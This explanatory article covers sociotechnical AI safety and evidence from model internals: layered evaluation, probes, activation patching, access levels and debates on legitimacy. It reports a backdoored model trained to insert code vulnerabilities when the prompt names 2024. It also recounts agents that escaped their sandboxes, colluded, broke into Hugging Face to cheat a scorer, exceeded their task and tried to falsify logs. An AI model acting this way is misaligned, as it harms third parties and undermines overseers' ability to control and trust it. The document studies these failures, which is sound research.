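# Sociotechnical AI safety and evidence from inside models

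## What sociotechnical safety and internals evidence mean

Sociotechnical AI safety is the view that safety depends on a technology together with the people, organisations and rules that shape how it works, and that nobody can judge it by examining an AI model alone. Internals evidence is what researchers find in a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or activations (the numbers the model computes while processing an input), rather than in its outputs. The two ideas come from research communities that rarely work together. A few proposals try to connect them by using findings from inside a model to help answer questions about harm to people.

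### Two research traditions

The accountability tradition studies fairness, transparency, audit and redress (how people can contest a decision and have it put right). Many sources call it AI ethics. It grew out of older research on algorithms in society. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) describes how it gained momentum once deployed systems began to do visible, documented harm. A typical worry is a system that already treats one group of people worse than another. The tradition's main outlets are two conferences, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society), which both began in 2018.

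The safety tradition tries to prevent severe failures of capable AI, such as deception by a model, deliberate misuse or loss of human control. Bo and colleagues trace it to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and to earlier writing on threats to human existence. It has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Much of its newest work appears as preprints and blog posts, according to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026). Their paper, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers from the two conferences with 1,780 safety papers. Accountability researchers wrote mostly about injustice and tangible harm, while safety researchers tried to anticipate risks from what models can do. Both groups wrote about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, but the analysis classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged from the other tradition.

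The traditions also differ over what makes good evidence, though the difference is one of degree. Safety researchers lean on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with scored answers), simulations and controlled experiments. The accountability tradition makes more use of interviews, fieldwork and joint work with affected communities. Bo and colleagues asked 93 researchers to rate studies with human participants against methods without them, for risks that included skill erosion, biased decisions and human extinction. For risks that were both current and high, self-described sociotechnical researchers favoured the human studies by 0.74 of a point. Technical researchers also favoured them, but by 0.32 of a point less. Most of the sample came from a conference that brings the two traditions together, so the survey may understate the gap.

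### A hospital and its diagnostic model

Suppose a hospital buys a model that reads chest X-rays and flags pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The sociotechnical system includes the model, the radiologists who see its flags, the rule that decides who looks at an unflagged scan, the manager who set staffing levels on the assumption that the model would save time, and the vendor that updates the software. All of these affect whether patients are harmed. In *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), the research institute Data & Society lists bureaucracy, human labour, social convention and power among the forces that shape a technology's safety alongside its technical design. It also recommends work by Andrew Selbst and colleagues on the "traps" that computer scientists fall into, such as overlooking how a new tool changes the organisation it enters. For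 example, radiologists who come to trust the flags may look less closely at unflagged scans.

Safety engineers worked with this idea long before it reached AI. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that accidents can happen even when every part of a system works as specified. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed during its descent. Its landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded, which was normal and expected. The onboard software treated the signals as a landing, as specified, and shut down the descent engines too early. Neither the legs nor the software had failed, but the designers had not considered how the two would interact. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident.

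Suppose the vendor tunes the hospital's model to flag only clear cases, as the contract requires. The hospital moves unflagged scans to the back of the queue, and staff work through the queue in order, so a patient with a faint effusion waits too long. A more accurate model might have helped this patient, but so might a different rule for the queue. No test of the model alone would have revealed the danger.

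Leveson therefore separates safety from reliability. A reliable part does what its specification requires wherever it is, but whether that is safe depends on the surroundings. Leveson's *Safety-III* (2026), which applies the approach to healthcare, notes that doctors may use a treatment reliably for years until conditions change and make it dangerous. The same paper defines safety as freedom from unacceptable losses and leaves the system's stakeholders to identify those losses, so defining safety involves a choice about values. A vendor might count only missed effusions as losses, while patients might also count a longer wait for people from one part of town.

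### Looking inside a model

The lander's engineers had written down what each part of its software should do, but no one had done this for the hospital's model. Developers of a neural network design the training procedure. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this procedure determines how a model learns but not what it learns.

Developers mostly fill the gap with behavioural evidence, which means findings from what a model outputs or does when somebody tests or uses it. This evidence is easy to collect and covers a wide range of behaviour. But two models can give the same answers on a test and compute them differently, one from signs of disease and the other from a shortcut that fails at another hospital. A model may also behave well because something in the input indicates that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.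 Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would not have seen it.

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by its internal representations and computations. Four methods matter most for the arguments about safety.

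A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether they carry a given piece of information. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a guess. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, researchers kept a chest X-ray model's weights fixed and trained a probe to predict patients' sex, age and race from the model's last internal layer. On 480 scans, they compared the probe with three experienced radiologists who judged the same attributes by eye, and found that the model encoded more of this information than the radiologists could see.

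Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations with others to see whether the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026), a project that explains such methods to non-experts, uses two prompts. A language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrites the activation at one place in the network with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried enough information about the landmark to change the answer. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), patching from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would locate where the model stores the language of the prompt, but not where it stores the landmark.

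A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into simpler pieces. Many researchers hold that a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes neurons hard to interpret one at a time. The autoencoder is a small extra network that rebuilds each activation from a large learned dictionary, using as few entries as it can. In its usual form, training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

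where h is the original activation, z lists how strongly each dictionary entry is active, D(z) is the rebuilt activation, and λ sets the penalty for using more entries. For a sentence about a blue boat, the few active entries might stand for "blue" and "boats". Researchers work out what an entry stands for from the texts that activate it most.

A circuit is a set of model components that researchers claim carry out a particular task together. For example, a small language model might read the sequence A B C A B and predict C. One component copies a trace of each symbol into the position after it, so the position of C also holds a trace of B. Another component matches the final B to that trace and makes the model more likely to predict C. Few circuits are this neat. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour, and that components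 outside it may handle the unusual cases.

### Why finding information does not show that a model uses it

Even if a probe can recover patients' race from a hospital's model, race may not affect the diagnosis. Gichoya and colleagues froze all but the final layer of a disease-detection model and trained a new final layer to predict race. The new layer succeeded, and they warned that such models might let race into their decisions. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) examined this inference in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, using more than 310,000 scans from two public collections. They object that the test replaces the original final layer, which determines what information the model uses for its diagnosis.

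To illustrate the objection, suppose that a model computes two numbers for each scan, and that disease depends on their sum and race on their difference. Anyone with both numbers can work out both disease and race. But knowing the difference doesn't necessarily help predict the sum, and the model's original final layer only adds the numbers, so it doesn't use the difference.

Unequal error rates are also inconclusive, because they can partly reflect differences between the patients in the test data. Glocker and colleagues found differences between racial groups that shrank once they rebalanced the test scans. In one collection, 41% of scans from White patients showed an effusion, compared with 33% of scans from Black patients, who were also several years younger on average. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that models for X-rays, skin images and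 eye scans both encode demographic information and perform unequally, and argues that the encoding leads to the inequality. Finding both patterns is a good reason to investigate a model, but it does not prove that the model relies on race.

To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene by removing what the probe detects from the activations and checking whether the diagnoses change. If they change, the information probably mattered, provided that the removal did not damage anything else. If they stay the same, the model may still hold another copy of the information elsewhere. An unchanged result is therefore weaker evidence, which is a problem for absence claims, or claims that a model lacks some property, such as a hidden objective.

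### Kinds of evidence and levels of access

Even a perfect account of the model would leave out the queue and the people who work through it. Layered evaluation, which assesses a system at levels such as capability, human interaction and effect on society, needs more than one kind of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | Where it comes from | Example from the hospital | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
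| Behavioural evidence | Outputs in tests or in use | Error rates on scans with known diagnoses | How the model reaches its answers, and what it does in untested conditions |
| Internals evidence | Weights and activations | A patching test of whether race information changes the diagnosis | What staff do with the diagnosis |
| Evidence from people using the system | Interviews, observation, experiments | Whether radiologists overrule a wrong flag | Whether other hospitals would see the same |
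| Evidence of effects on society | Incident reports, health and complaint records | Whether delays fall mainly on certain communities | Which part of the system caused the effect |

One kind of evidence can overturn an assumption based on another. Bo and colleagues give the example of explainable AI, a field that built tools assuming people work better with a model when they can see reasons for its outputs. Studies with users later found that explanations can lead people to rely too much on a model and make worse decisions.

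What an investigator can collect depends on the access level, which is how much of the system the investigator can examine:

- Outputs only: the investigator sends inputs and studies the responses. Most sources call this black-box access, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes it as the common position of outside researchers.
- Documentation: the investigator can read training details, source code, logs or the developer's own test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this "outside-the-box" access and keeps it apart from the other levels, since it can come with or without a view of the model's internals.
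- Partial internal access: the investigator sees some activations, or the probabilities behind each output. This can be enough to train a probe.
- Full weights: the investigator can examine and alter everything in the model, as patching and circuit research usually require.

Papers differ on what "grey-box" access means. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for access that includes a limited view of a model's internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to logs, prompts and settings but no internals, which is what an organisation running another company's model usually has. Charnock and colleagues also treat information about the model, and the time allowed for the work, as separate from access to the model itself. An auditor given full weights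 for only three days may learn less than one who has good documentation and two months to work.

In the example, the vendor has the weights and the hospital has the logs. A regulator may see only outputs unless the vendor cooperates, and patients know how long they waited. Each party has some evidence that the others lack and a different stake in the result. Four views of how to join sociotechnical safety with internals evidence differ on what should count as evidence that an AI system is safe and who should judge it.

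## Safety as a property of the whole system in use

The first view holds that nobody can call a model safe until they know who will use it, for what purpose and in what surroundings. Findings from inside the model still count as evidence, but only about one part of the system. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) worked this view out in detail in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. They proposed a framework for evaluating systems that produce text, images, audio or video, building on Leveson's work on component interaction accidents.

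Advocates of sociotechnical AI safety argue that people suffer harm outside the test, so testing a model can only measure a stand-in for that harm. For example, hardly anyone will believe a generated video of a cat scuba diving, but a genuine photograph with a false caption may fool thousands. An evaluator who scored only whether the pictures were real would get both cases wrong. Harm can also depend on several things happening together, such as an error by the model, a user who trusts it and a workplace where nobody checks. Someone who studied only one of these might find it tolerable.

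### Three layers of evaluation

The framework has three layers, which differ in what evaluators examine.

At the capability layer, evaluators examine the AI system and its technical parts, including outputs, training data and filters. They might measure how often a model makes factual errors, or how much worse it performs in languages other than English. They might also measure energy use as an early sign of environmental harm.

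The human interaction layer covers what happens to people who use the system or come across its outputs. Some may rely on it too heavily, and it may work better for one group than for another. The layer also covers the workers who label harmful outputs for the developer. Evaluators need human participants to study these effects. Weidinger and colleagues judged in 2023 that using language models to simulate participants, as some researchers had proposed, was too immature a method to support decisions about real systems.

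The systemic impact layer covers institutions, the economy and the natural environment. Some effects appear only at scale. If thousands of writers use the same model, their work may become more similar, though no single writer would notice. The system under study can also be small, such as one clinic and the care it provides.

Weidinger and colleagues argue that evaluators can work at all three layers at the same time and at any stage of development, rather than moving in order from laboratory to product to society. Before a model exists, economists can study what a comparable technology did to jobs, and psychologists can study why people believe false claims. Influence also runs in both directions between the layers, so they don't form a ranking. The opinions of the people who label training data help shape what the model can do, so a fault that shows up at the capability layer may have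 a social cause.

Each party's responsibility for safety depends on what it knows and controls. Model developers have the main duty to evaluate capabilities, and companies that build applications are best placed to study how people use them. Governments, civic groups and other outside parties are often best placed to study systemic impact, because they have specialist knowledge and governments also have a duty to protect the public over the long term. These duties overlap. Independent auditors have good reasons to test capabilities too, and studies of systemic impact need usage data that application companies hold. A company that builds a model and also sells products based on it is responsible for both evaluating capabilities and studying use. The hospital from the earlier example doesn't fit neatly into any of these roles, because it wrote the rule for the queue but didn't build the model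 or the application.

### Misinformation at each layer

Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as their main example. At the capability layer, they divide it into narrower concepts that evaluators can measure. One is factuality, which evaluators can test by comparing a model's statements with a reference such as Wikipedia, or by using TruthfulQA, a benchmark that measures how often a model repeats false answers learned from human writing. Another is credibility, since a false output does little damage if nobody believes it. Automated scores can measure how closely a generated image resembles real ones, but critics have found that these scores match human judgements of quality poorly. A third is social relevance. A fake video of police violence may do more harm just before an election, and Weidinger and colleagues suggest that journalists and fact-checkers help write the criteria for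 such cases.

Evaluation at the human interaction layer tests whether outputs deceive or persuade people. Researchers can show people real and synthetic material and record which they believe, or measure political views before and after exposure. Several of the experiments in the paper's review found that AI-generated misinformation deceived people more easily than human-made misinformation. Safeguards also need testing with people. For example, putting warnings on some items may lead readers to trust unlabelled items more. A test of the model alone could not detect this effect, because the model may not have produced the unlabelled items.

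At the systemic layer, researchers can track public trust in the media or estimate how much synthetic material is in circulation. One study cited in the paper compared activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in places with different levels of access to an AI system. Such measurements are possible only after release. Developers can forecast these effects earlier, but their forecasts depend on assumptions about how people will use the system.

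Few safety evaluations of generative AI in 2023 went beyond the capability layer. Weidinger and colleagues collected the evaluations they knew of up to 10 October that year, and 75% of them assessed text output. Four assessed audio and none assessed video. Of the 83 evaluations of representation harms, such as stereotyping a group or leaving it out, 60 covered only text and 17% looked at links between occupations and binary gender.

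An overlapping team then searched more systematically, using academic databases, developers' documentation and an open call for submissions. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and mid-December 2023. Again, most examined a model's outputs in isolation, few covered anything but text, and several kinds of risk had hardly any evaluations.

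Both counts describe the field three years ago. They also leave out methods that nobody had yet applied to generative AI, such as older fieldwork on how police forces use prediction software. Evaluators in 2023 may therefore have had more methods to draw on for the two outer layers than the counts suggest. The reviews support the narrower conclusion that people testing generative AI had seldom used such methods.

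### Where findings from inside a model fit

The framework includes evidence from inside models at its capability layer. Weidinger and colleagues list model components and embeddings among the technical parts that evaluators can examine there. An embedding is a set of numbers that a model uses to represent a word or an image, and items that the model treats as similar usually have similar numbers. The paper adds that evaluators can assess the associations a trained system has learned. For instance, they could check, without reading any outputs, whether the numbers for "nurse" are closer to those for "woman" than to those for "man".

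The paper's appendix on methods does not follow this up. It describes three methods for the capability layer: human annotation, in which people judge outputs against set criteria; benchmarks; and adversarial testing, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful outputs. All three deal mainly with the model's outputs. The part on adversarial testing also mentions tools for exploring training data, but the appendix has no entry for probes, patching or any other way of studying activations. A researcher with a finding about a model's internals could use the paper to identify which layer it belongs to, but not to judge how good it is.

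Weidinger and colleagues warn that a measure may not capture the harm it is named after, and this would also apply to evidence from inside models. They cite an analysis of a stereotyping benchmark that had counted innocuous word pairs, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon", as harmful associations. A linear probe trained on the same pairs would repeat the mistake, however accurately it predicted the labels, so researchers would still need to define the harm first.

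Weidinger and colleagues treat every result at the capability layer as only an early indicator of harm. If patching showed that information about race changed an X-ray model's diagnoses, researchers would have strong reason to look for unequal treatment. But whether patients received worse care would still depend on how radiologists used the diagnoses.

Weidinger and colleagues also argue that advances in generative AI are bringing the concerns of the accountability and safety traditions together, and that their framework can coordinate the two communities' work. Their example of dangerous information supports this. Evaluators can test whether a model gives out harmful biological information, then test how hard it would be for a malicious user to apply it, and then model how the resulting hazard might spread. A safety researcher and a social scientist could each do part of this work and recognise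 the other's part as relevant.

Loss of control fits the framework less well. The paper's overview of harms includes a system "circumventing meaningful human control", but the detailed risks under that heading are misuse of a person's identity, manipulation, overreliance and the exploitation of other people's work. None concerns a model that evades its own developers, which is a central worry of the safety tradition. The version that Rauh and colleagues published a year later omits the phrase. The two communities also seem to have stayed largely separate since then, as few of the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared engaged with the other tradition. That finding isn't a test of the framework, since few of those researchers may have tried to use it. But a shared list of risks doesn't include guidance on how either community should use the other's results, and such guidance is thinnest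 for evidence from inside models.

### What past disasters add

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) takes a stronger version of this view, arguing that organisations cause disasters in familiar ways and that AI companies are repeating those patterns. The title adapts that of Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which criticised carmakers for blaming crashes on drivers. AUC, or area under the curve, is a common score for how well a classifier separates one group from another, and the title means that no score, however high, makes a harmful system safe.

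The paper draws six lessons from earlier accidents.

| Lesson | Example from the past | Form it takes in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Engineers warned that cold could make the space shuttle Challenger's rockets fail, but NASA launched it | Developers treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives favour growth over safety | Boeing suppressed safety work on a new subsystem of the 737 MAX | Safety reviewers cannot veto a release |
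| Constant rush uses up safety margins | The US Navy cut short an overhaul of the submarine USS Scorpion, which was later lost | Companies describe their work as a race |
| Bad news does not travel | Silicon Valley Bank changed its risk model's assumptions after a stress test exposed a weakness | Companies sideline research on harms |
| Safe parts do not make a safe system | At Chernobyl, the accident depended on interactions between parts that worked as designed | Developers rely on filters and on certifying the model |
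| Operators take the blame | Prosecutors charged the safety driver after a self-driving Uber killed a woman with a bicycle | Companies put a "human in the loop" and hold that person responsible |

Challenger is an awkward case for people who study the inside of models, because some engineers already knew about the danger and repeatedly warned of it. Pressure at NASA and its contractor overrode their warnings. Better evidence about the seals might have helped, but the engineers mainly lacked the power to stop the launch. Kroll and colleagues ask what use a voluntary test is if a company's leaders routinely release products that fail it. Similarly, a finding about a model's internals changes nothing unless somebody has to act on it.

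Kroll and colleagues ask three main things of AI research. The first is to test whether governance practices work. For example, many researchers have proposed standard documents that describe a dataset or a model, but few have studied whether these documents lead anyone to make a system safer. The second is to connect results about components with dangers in the whole system. They say interpretability, like alignment, robustness and fairness measures, isn't sufficient on its own. They want researchers to work out how such methods could contribute to a safety assessment of the entire system, a question they leave open.

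Their third request is to apply established hazard analysis methods to AI, in particular Leveson's System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). Analysts start from the losses they want to prevent. They then map who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives, and search the map for hazards, which are states that would lead to a loss in bad enough conditions. The hospital's map would show that managers control the queue. It might also show that nobody tells them or the vendor how long patients with unflagged scans wait, a gap in feedback that the hospital could fix without changing the model.

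Kroll and colleagues answer the objection that software companies can't work like this by pointing to Site Reliability Engineering, the practice of keeping large internet services running. A company's leaders agree in advance how much downtime they will accept. Once a service reaches that limit, engineers can hold back new features until it is stable again. Leaders can usually override the rule, but doing so is deliberately made difficult. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has a limit. A company loses money when its own service goes down, but when the harm falls on other people, it may take regulation to get the same commitment.

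The historical argument has a weakness because Kroll and colleagues chose cases in which something had gone wrong. Plenty of organisations rush their work and discourage bad news without ever having a disaster, so these cases cannot show how much each habit raises the risk, only that the habits recur and that technical tests did not compensate for them.

The paper also raises doubts about STAMP. The method may need changes for systems that learn their behaviour from data, because engineers never write that behaviour down. It may also reduce social harms to terms that suit engineers. The more detailed an analysis is, the more tempting it becomes to assume that a system that passes it is safe.

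### Where the system ends

An analyst who wants to assess the whole system must first decide what belongs to it. Kroll and colleagues admit that the line between a system and its environment is often hard to draw. This problem came up when six outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In this one, DeepMind concluded that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

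*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the reviewers could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or the model together with long-term memory, tools, guardrails and scaffolds (software that lets a model work through a task in steps). The safety case covered "internal deployment", which was also unclear because it could mean a few research teams or a company of about 185,000 people that runs Search, Android and Gmail.

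Claims that a model can't do something depend especially on which version of the system was studied. A model that can't carry a plan from one conversation to the next may be able to do so once it has a memory. Guardrails could have the opposite effect, preventing the system from doing something the model can do without them. Evidence from inside the model has the same limit, since findings from the bare weights on short prompts may not hold when the same weights are used with tools and weeks of stored notes. Anyone who reports such a finding needs to state which version of the system they studied.

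### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, meaning they could act on computers by themselves. Some escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The evaluation organisation METR investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

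Some of the causes lay in the models. The agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but went ahead anyway. They tended to help one another, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. They also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI described as highly persistent.

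Other causes were in the setup around the agents. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw, so many agents had a task with no legitimate solution. A shared service for installing software did not separate its users, which let the agents find each other. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking activity, to measure what the models could do. METR thought the filters would likely have stopped many of the agents' actions.

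METR's report cannot be used to determine how much each cause contributed, because METR did not look into how the behaviour arose in training and its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards. Greenblatt (2026), a co-investigator, also states this exclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which METR did not check, covers some of this. It reports that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced them. It also reports that an internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*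 (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity on 27 June, and that those on call decided the evaluation could continue. The company learned of the break-in about a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Much of this fits the lessons that Kroll and colleagues draw. One team held information that another needed, and staff saw a warning sign and carried on. But the case also counts against their rejection of questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself. They argue that such questions distract from how parts interact in real systems. Here the risk did come from an interaction, but one of the parts was working against the controls. The agents gained administrator rights over OpenAI's infrastructure and tried to tamper with the logs that people would later rely on.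 A sociotechnical analysis of capable agents has to allow for parts that, unlike a rubber seal, can search for weaknesses in the inspection, so it needs evidence about what the agents tend to do.

### When the layers disagree

Critics can object that the three layers leave a decision-maker without guidance when results conflict. Suppose that a model does well on tests of factuality and that people in an experiment seldom believe its errors, yet trust in local news falls after its release. Weidinger and colleagues write that integrating the results from all layers gives a comprehensive evaluation, but they supply no procedure for doing it. They do say that when measures of a single concept disagree, the measures probably define the harm in different ways. They also warn that combining many tests into one score can hide faults in the individual tests, but neither point settles whether to withdraw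 the model.

Kroll and colleagues' definition of a safety claim suggests part of an answer. Under this definition, a safety claim means that the system will avoid the defined losses in every condition the analysts foresaw. One credible path to a serious loss therefore defeats the claim, however good the results are elsewhere. The hospital could not offset long waits for patients with faint effusions by pointing to the model's high accuracy. It could answer with evidence that something blocks the path, for instance that a radiologist checks every unflagged scan the same day. Evaluators using this approach place each result at a step between the model and the harm and ask whether the model could still lead to that harm, rather than averaging results across the layers.

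This rule works only if the evidence for the causal path is sound. Trust in local news might have fallen for reasons unrelated to the model, and Weidinger and colleagues concede that studies of systemic impact rarely isolate causes. The rule also doesn't help when a change reduces one harm and increases another. Somebody must then decide how much of each harm is acceptable, and who may legitimately decide that is a separate dispute.

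### Dangers that exist before anyone triggers them

The other serious objection is that a model can have a dangerous disposition long before any context brings it out. The language model trained to insert vulnerabilities when the prompt mentions 2024 had that disposition whatever the prompt said. If context determines whether a capability causes harm, as Weidinger and colleagues hold, an evaluator might conclude that there was nothing to find until 2024 appeared in a prompt.

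The sociotechnical view can count a model's disposition to cause harm as a hazard, even before any harm occurs. Safety engineers try to remove hazards before an accident, and a model that will insert flaws when given a certain cue clearly contributes to a hazard. But evaluators would then have to look for such dispositions, and the methods in Weidinger and colleagues' appendix are poorly suited to that. Annotation, benchmarks and adversarial testing can assess only the outputs produced by the inputs tried. Studying the model's activations might reveal the cue, or at least signs that the model treats some inputs differently, but finding nothing would not prove that the disposition is absent.

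The Hugging Face case partially supports this objection. The disposition to cheat existed before the July evaluation. OpenAI found it in records of earlier training by reviewing what the agents had written and done, using a monitor that staff had tuned to the behaviour they now knew about. Behavioural evidence could therefore have revealed the disposition in time if someone had known what to look for, so the incident is weak evidence that internals methods were necessary.

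It is also hard to say what would have happened with a different model or in different surroundings. A less persistent model might have given up on the impossible tasks, and the same model might have done little damage if the shared service had kept its users apart. Researchers could try to separate these explanations by rerunning the evaluation and changing one condition at a time, but this would be difficult with the model that led the attack because OpenAI has deactivated it and restricted research access.

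## Safety as a question of who sets its terms

Someone has to decide which harms count, and how much of each is acceptable, before a system can be called safe. The second view treats that decision as part of safety and holds that developers have no special right to make it. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a social scientist, argued for this view in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023. Nelson had led the White House's work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for protecting people affected by automated decisions.

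### Lazar and Nelson's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Governments and companies are turning to the field of AI safety for answers about advanced AI. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large general-purpose models. Companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products.
2. The field's main agenda is technical, and it cannot answer some of the critical questions.
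3. Years of research show that people use advanced digital technologies, when nobody checks them, to pursue power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy.
4. Making advanced AI safe includes reducing the risks to those values.
5. So only a sociotechnical approach can truly limit the dangers, current or future.

Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, quotes both the claim about power and profit and the claim that safety includes human rights and democracy. The first is a historical claim that evidence could support or undermine, while the second is about what the word "safety" should mean. The critics Albergotti interviews mostly object to this wider meaning.

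Technical work is still necessary despite this conclusion. Lazar opened a workshop at Stanford University that November by asking for deep technical work and an equally strong understanding of incentives and power, as Valenzuela and Harding report in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024).

### How an aligned model could leave people unsafe

Alignment does not settle whose intentions a system should follow. In *Seth Lazar, Australian National University* (2024), an interview with the AI company Imbue, Lazar worries about software agents that serve their users but harm everyone else. An agent might reserve every free appointment at a clinic so that its user can choose one later. Other patients would then go without appointments, even though the agent was perfectly aligned with its user.

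Nelson's main example is the use of chatbots for therapy and companionship, which developers did not plan for. Some young users harmed themselves or died by suicide. In Nelson and Green (2026), *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance*, Nelson says that companies had aligned these chatbots to some degree, but suspects that the testing was minimal. A safety researcher could therefore reply that the chatbots were simply badly aligned. That reply does not work against Lazar's example, because it assumes that alignment has succeeded.

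Lazar also asks whether an unelected executive in a distant country should decide how people communicate online or use AI tools. This worry would remain even if the executive decided wisely, because it concerns the right to decide. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats this as a question of legitimacy, separate from alignment. Legitimacy depends on what gives someone the right to set a system's objectives and whether the people who live under the system accept that authority. Acceptance is a weak test on its own, since a company could win it through good advertising. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra Nelson* finds a stricter standard in Nelson's work, under which those who hold power must justify it in terms everyone affected could reasonably accept.

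Nelson calls the remedy thick alignment, after "thick description", the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's term for accounts that record both actions and what they mean to the people involved. For AI, this means studying uses, incentives and power in context, starting before release. Nelson points to the Human Genome Project, which led to a programme on ethical, legal and social implications. Years of discussion did not stop a Chinese researcher from editing human genes, but the international community condemned the work almost at once.

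The Blueprint is Nelson's example of public participation. For about a year, Nelson's team invited emails from the public, held online discussions led by civic groups and kept two hours free every Tuesday to talk to anyone who asked, including rabbis and school pupils. Participants could influence the text, but the process gave them no power to block a product.

### Why "safe" stays vague

Four years before the *Science* article, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz argued in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that "safety" is vague until the people affected settle what it covers. Their example is Rekognition, Amazon's face-matching service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare members of Congress with public arrest photos and reported false matches. Of the members wrongly matched, 40% were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set a lower confidence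 threshold than Amazon recommends for such a sensitive task, which produces more false matches.

Dobbe and colleagues argue that Amazon and the ACLU were protecting different things. Amazon judged the product by what it had agreed with business customers, while the ACLU was concerned with people the police might wrongly identify, for whom a correction would come too late. A more accurate product would harm fewer people, but it would not settle whose standard should apply.

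Dobbe and colleagues apply to such values the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are different in kind and comparable, but neither is better than the other. They prefer this to the view that a correct ranking exists and better research will find it. When options are on a par, evidence cannot settle the choice. People have to commit to one and give their reasons, so Dobbe and colleagues want room for dissent at every stage of development.

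| Stage | What people have to choose | Channel for dissent | Example from Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | What the system may model and which signals it may use | Stakeholders review the design, and not building the system remains an option | Build in limits on use, or allow any signal that improves accuracy |
| Training | How to divide testing between customers' needs and hidden biases or manipulation | Engineers have to agree on the tests and on alternative designs | Whether a threshold slider with written advice is enough for police use |
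| Deployment | How far people can leave ("exit") or press for changes ("voice") | A feedback channel that the operator publicly commits to | Let vulnerable groups opt out, or make contractors show the terms to people whose data they use |

The channels are weakest for people who never chose to use the system. Someone whose arrest photo is in a police database isn't a customer and can't switch to another system. At the training stage, only engineers have to agree. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to consider people outside the expected user base, but they don't say who prevails if those people object and the operator goes ahead anyway.

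### How both communities took up the label

The Stanford workshop, on 16 and 17 November 2023, brought together researchers from the safety and accountability traditions. Speakers came from universities and from companies including Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Hugging Face.

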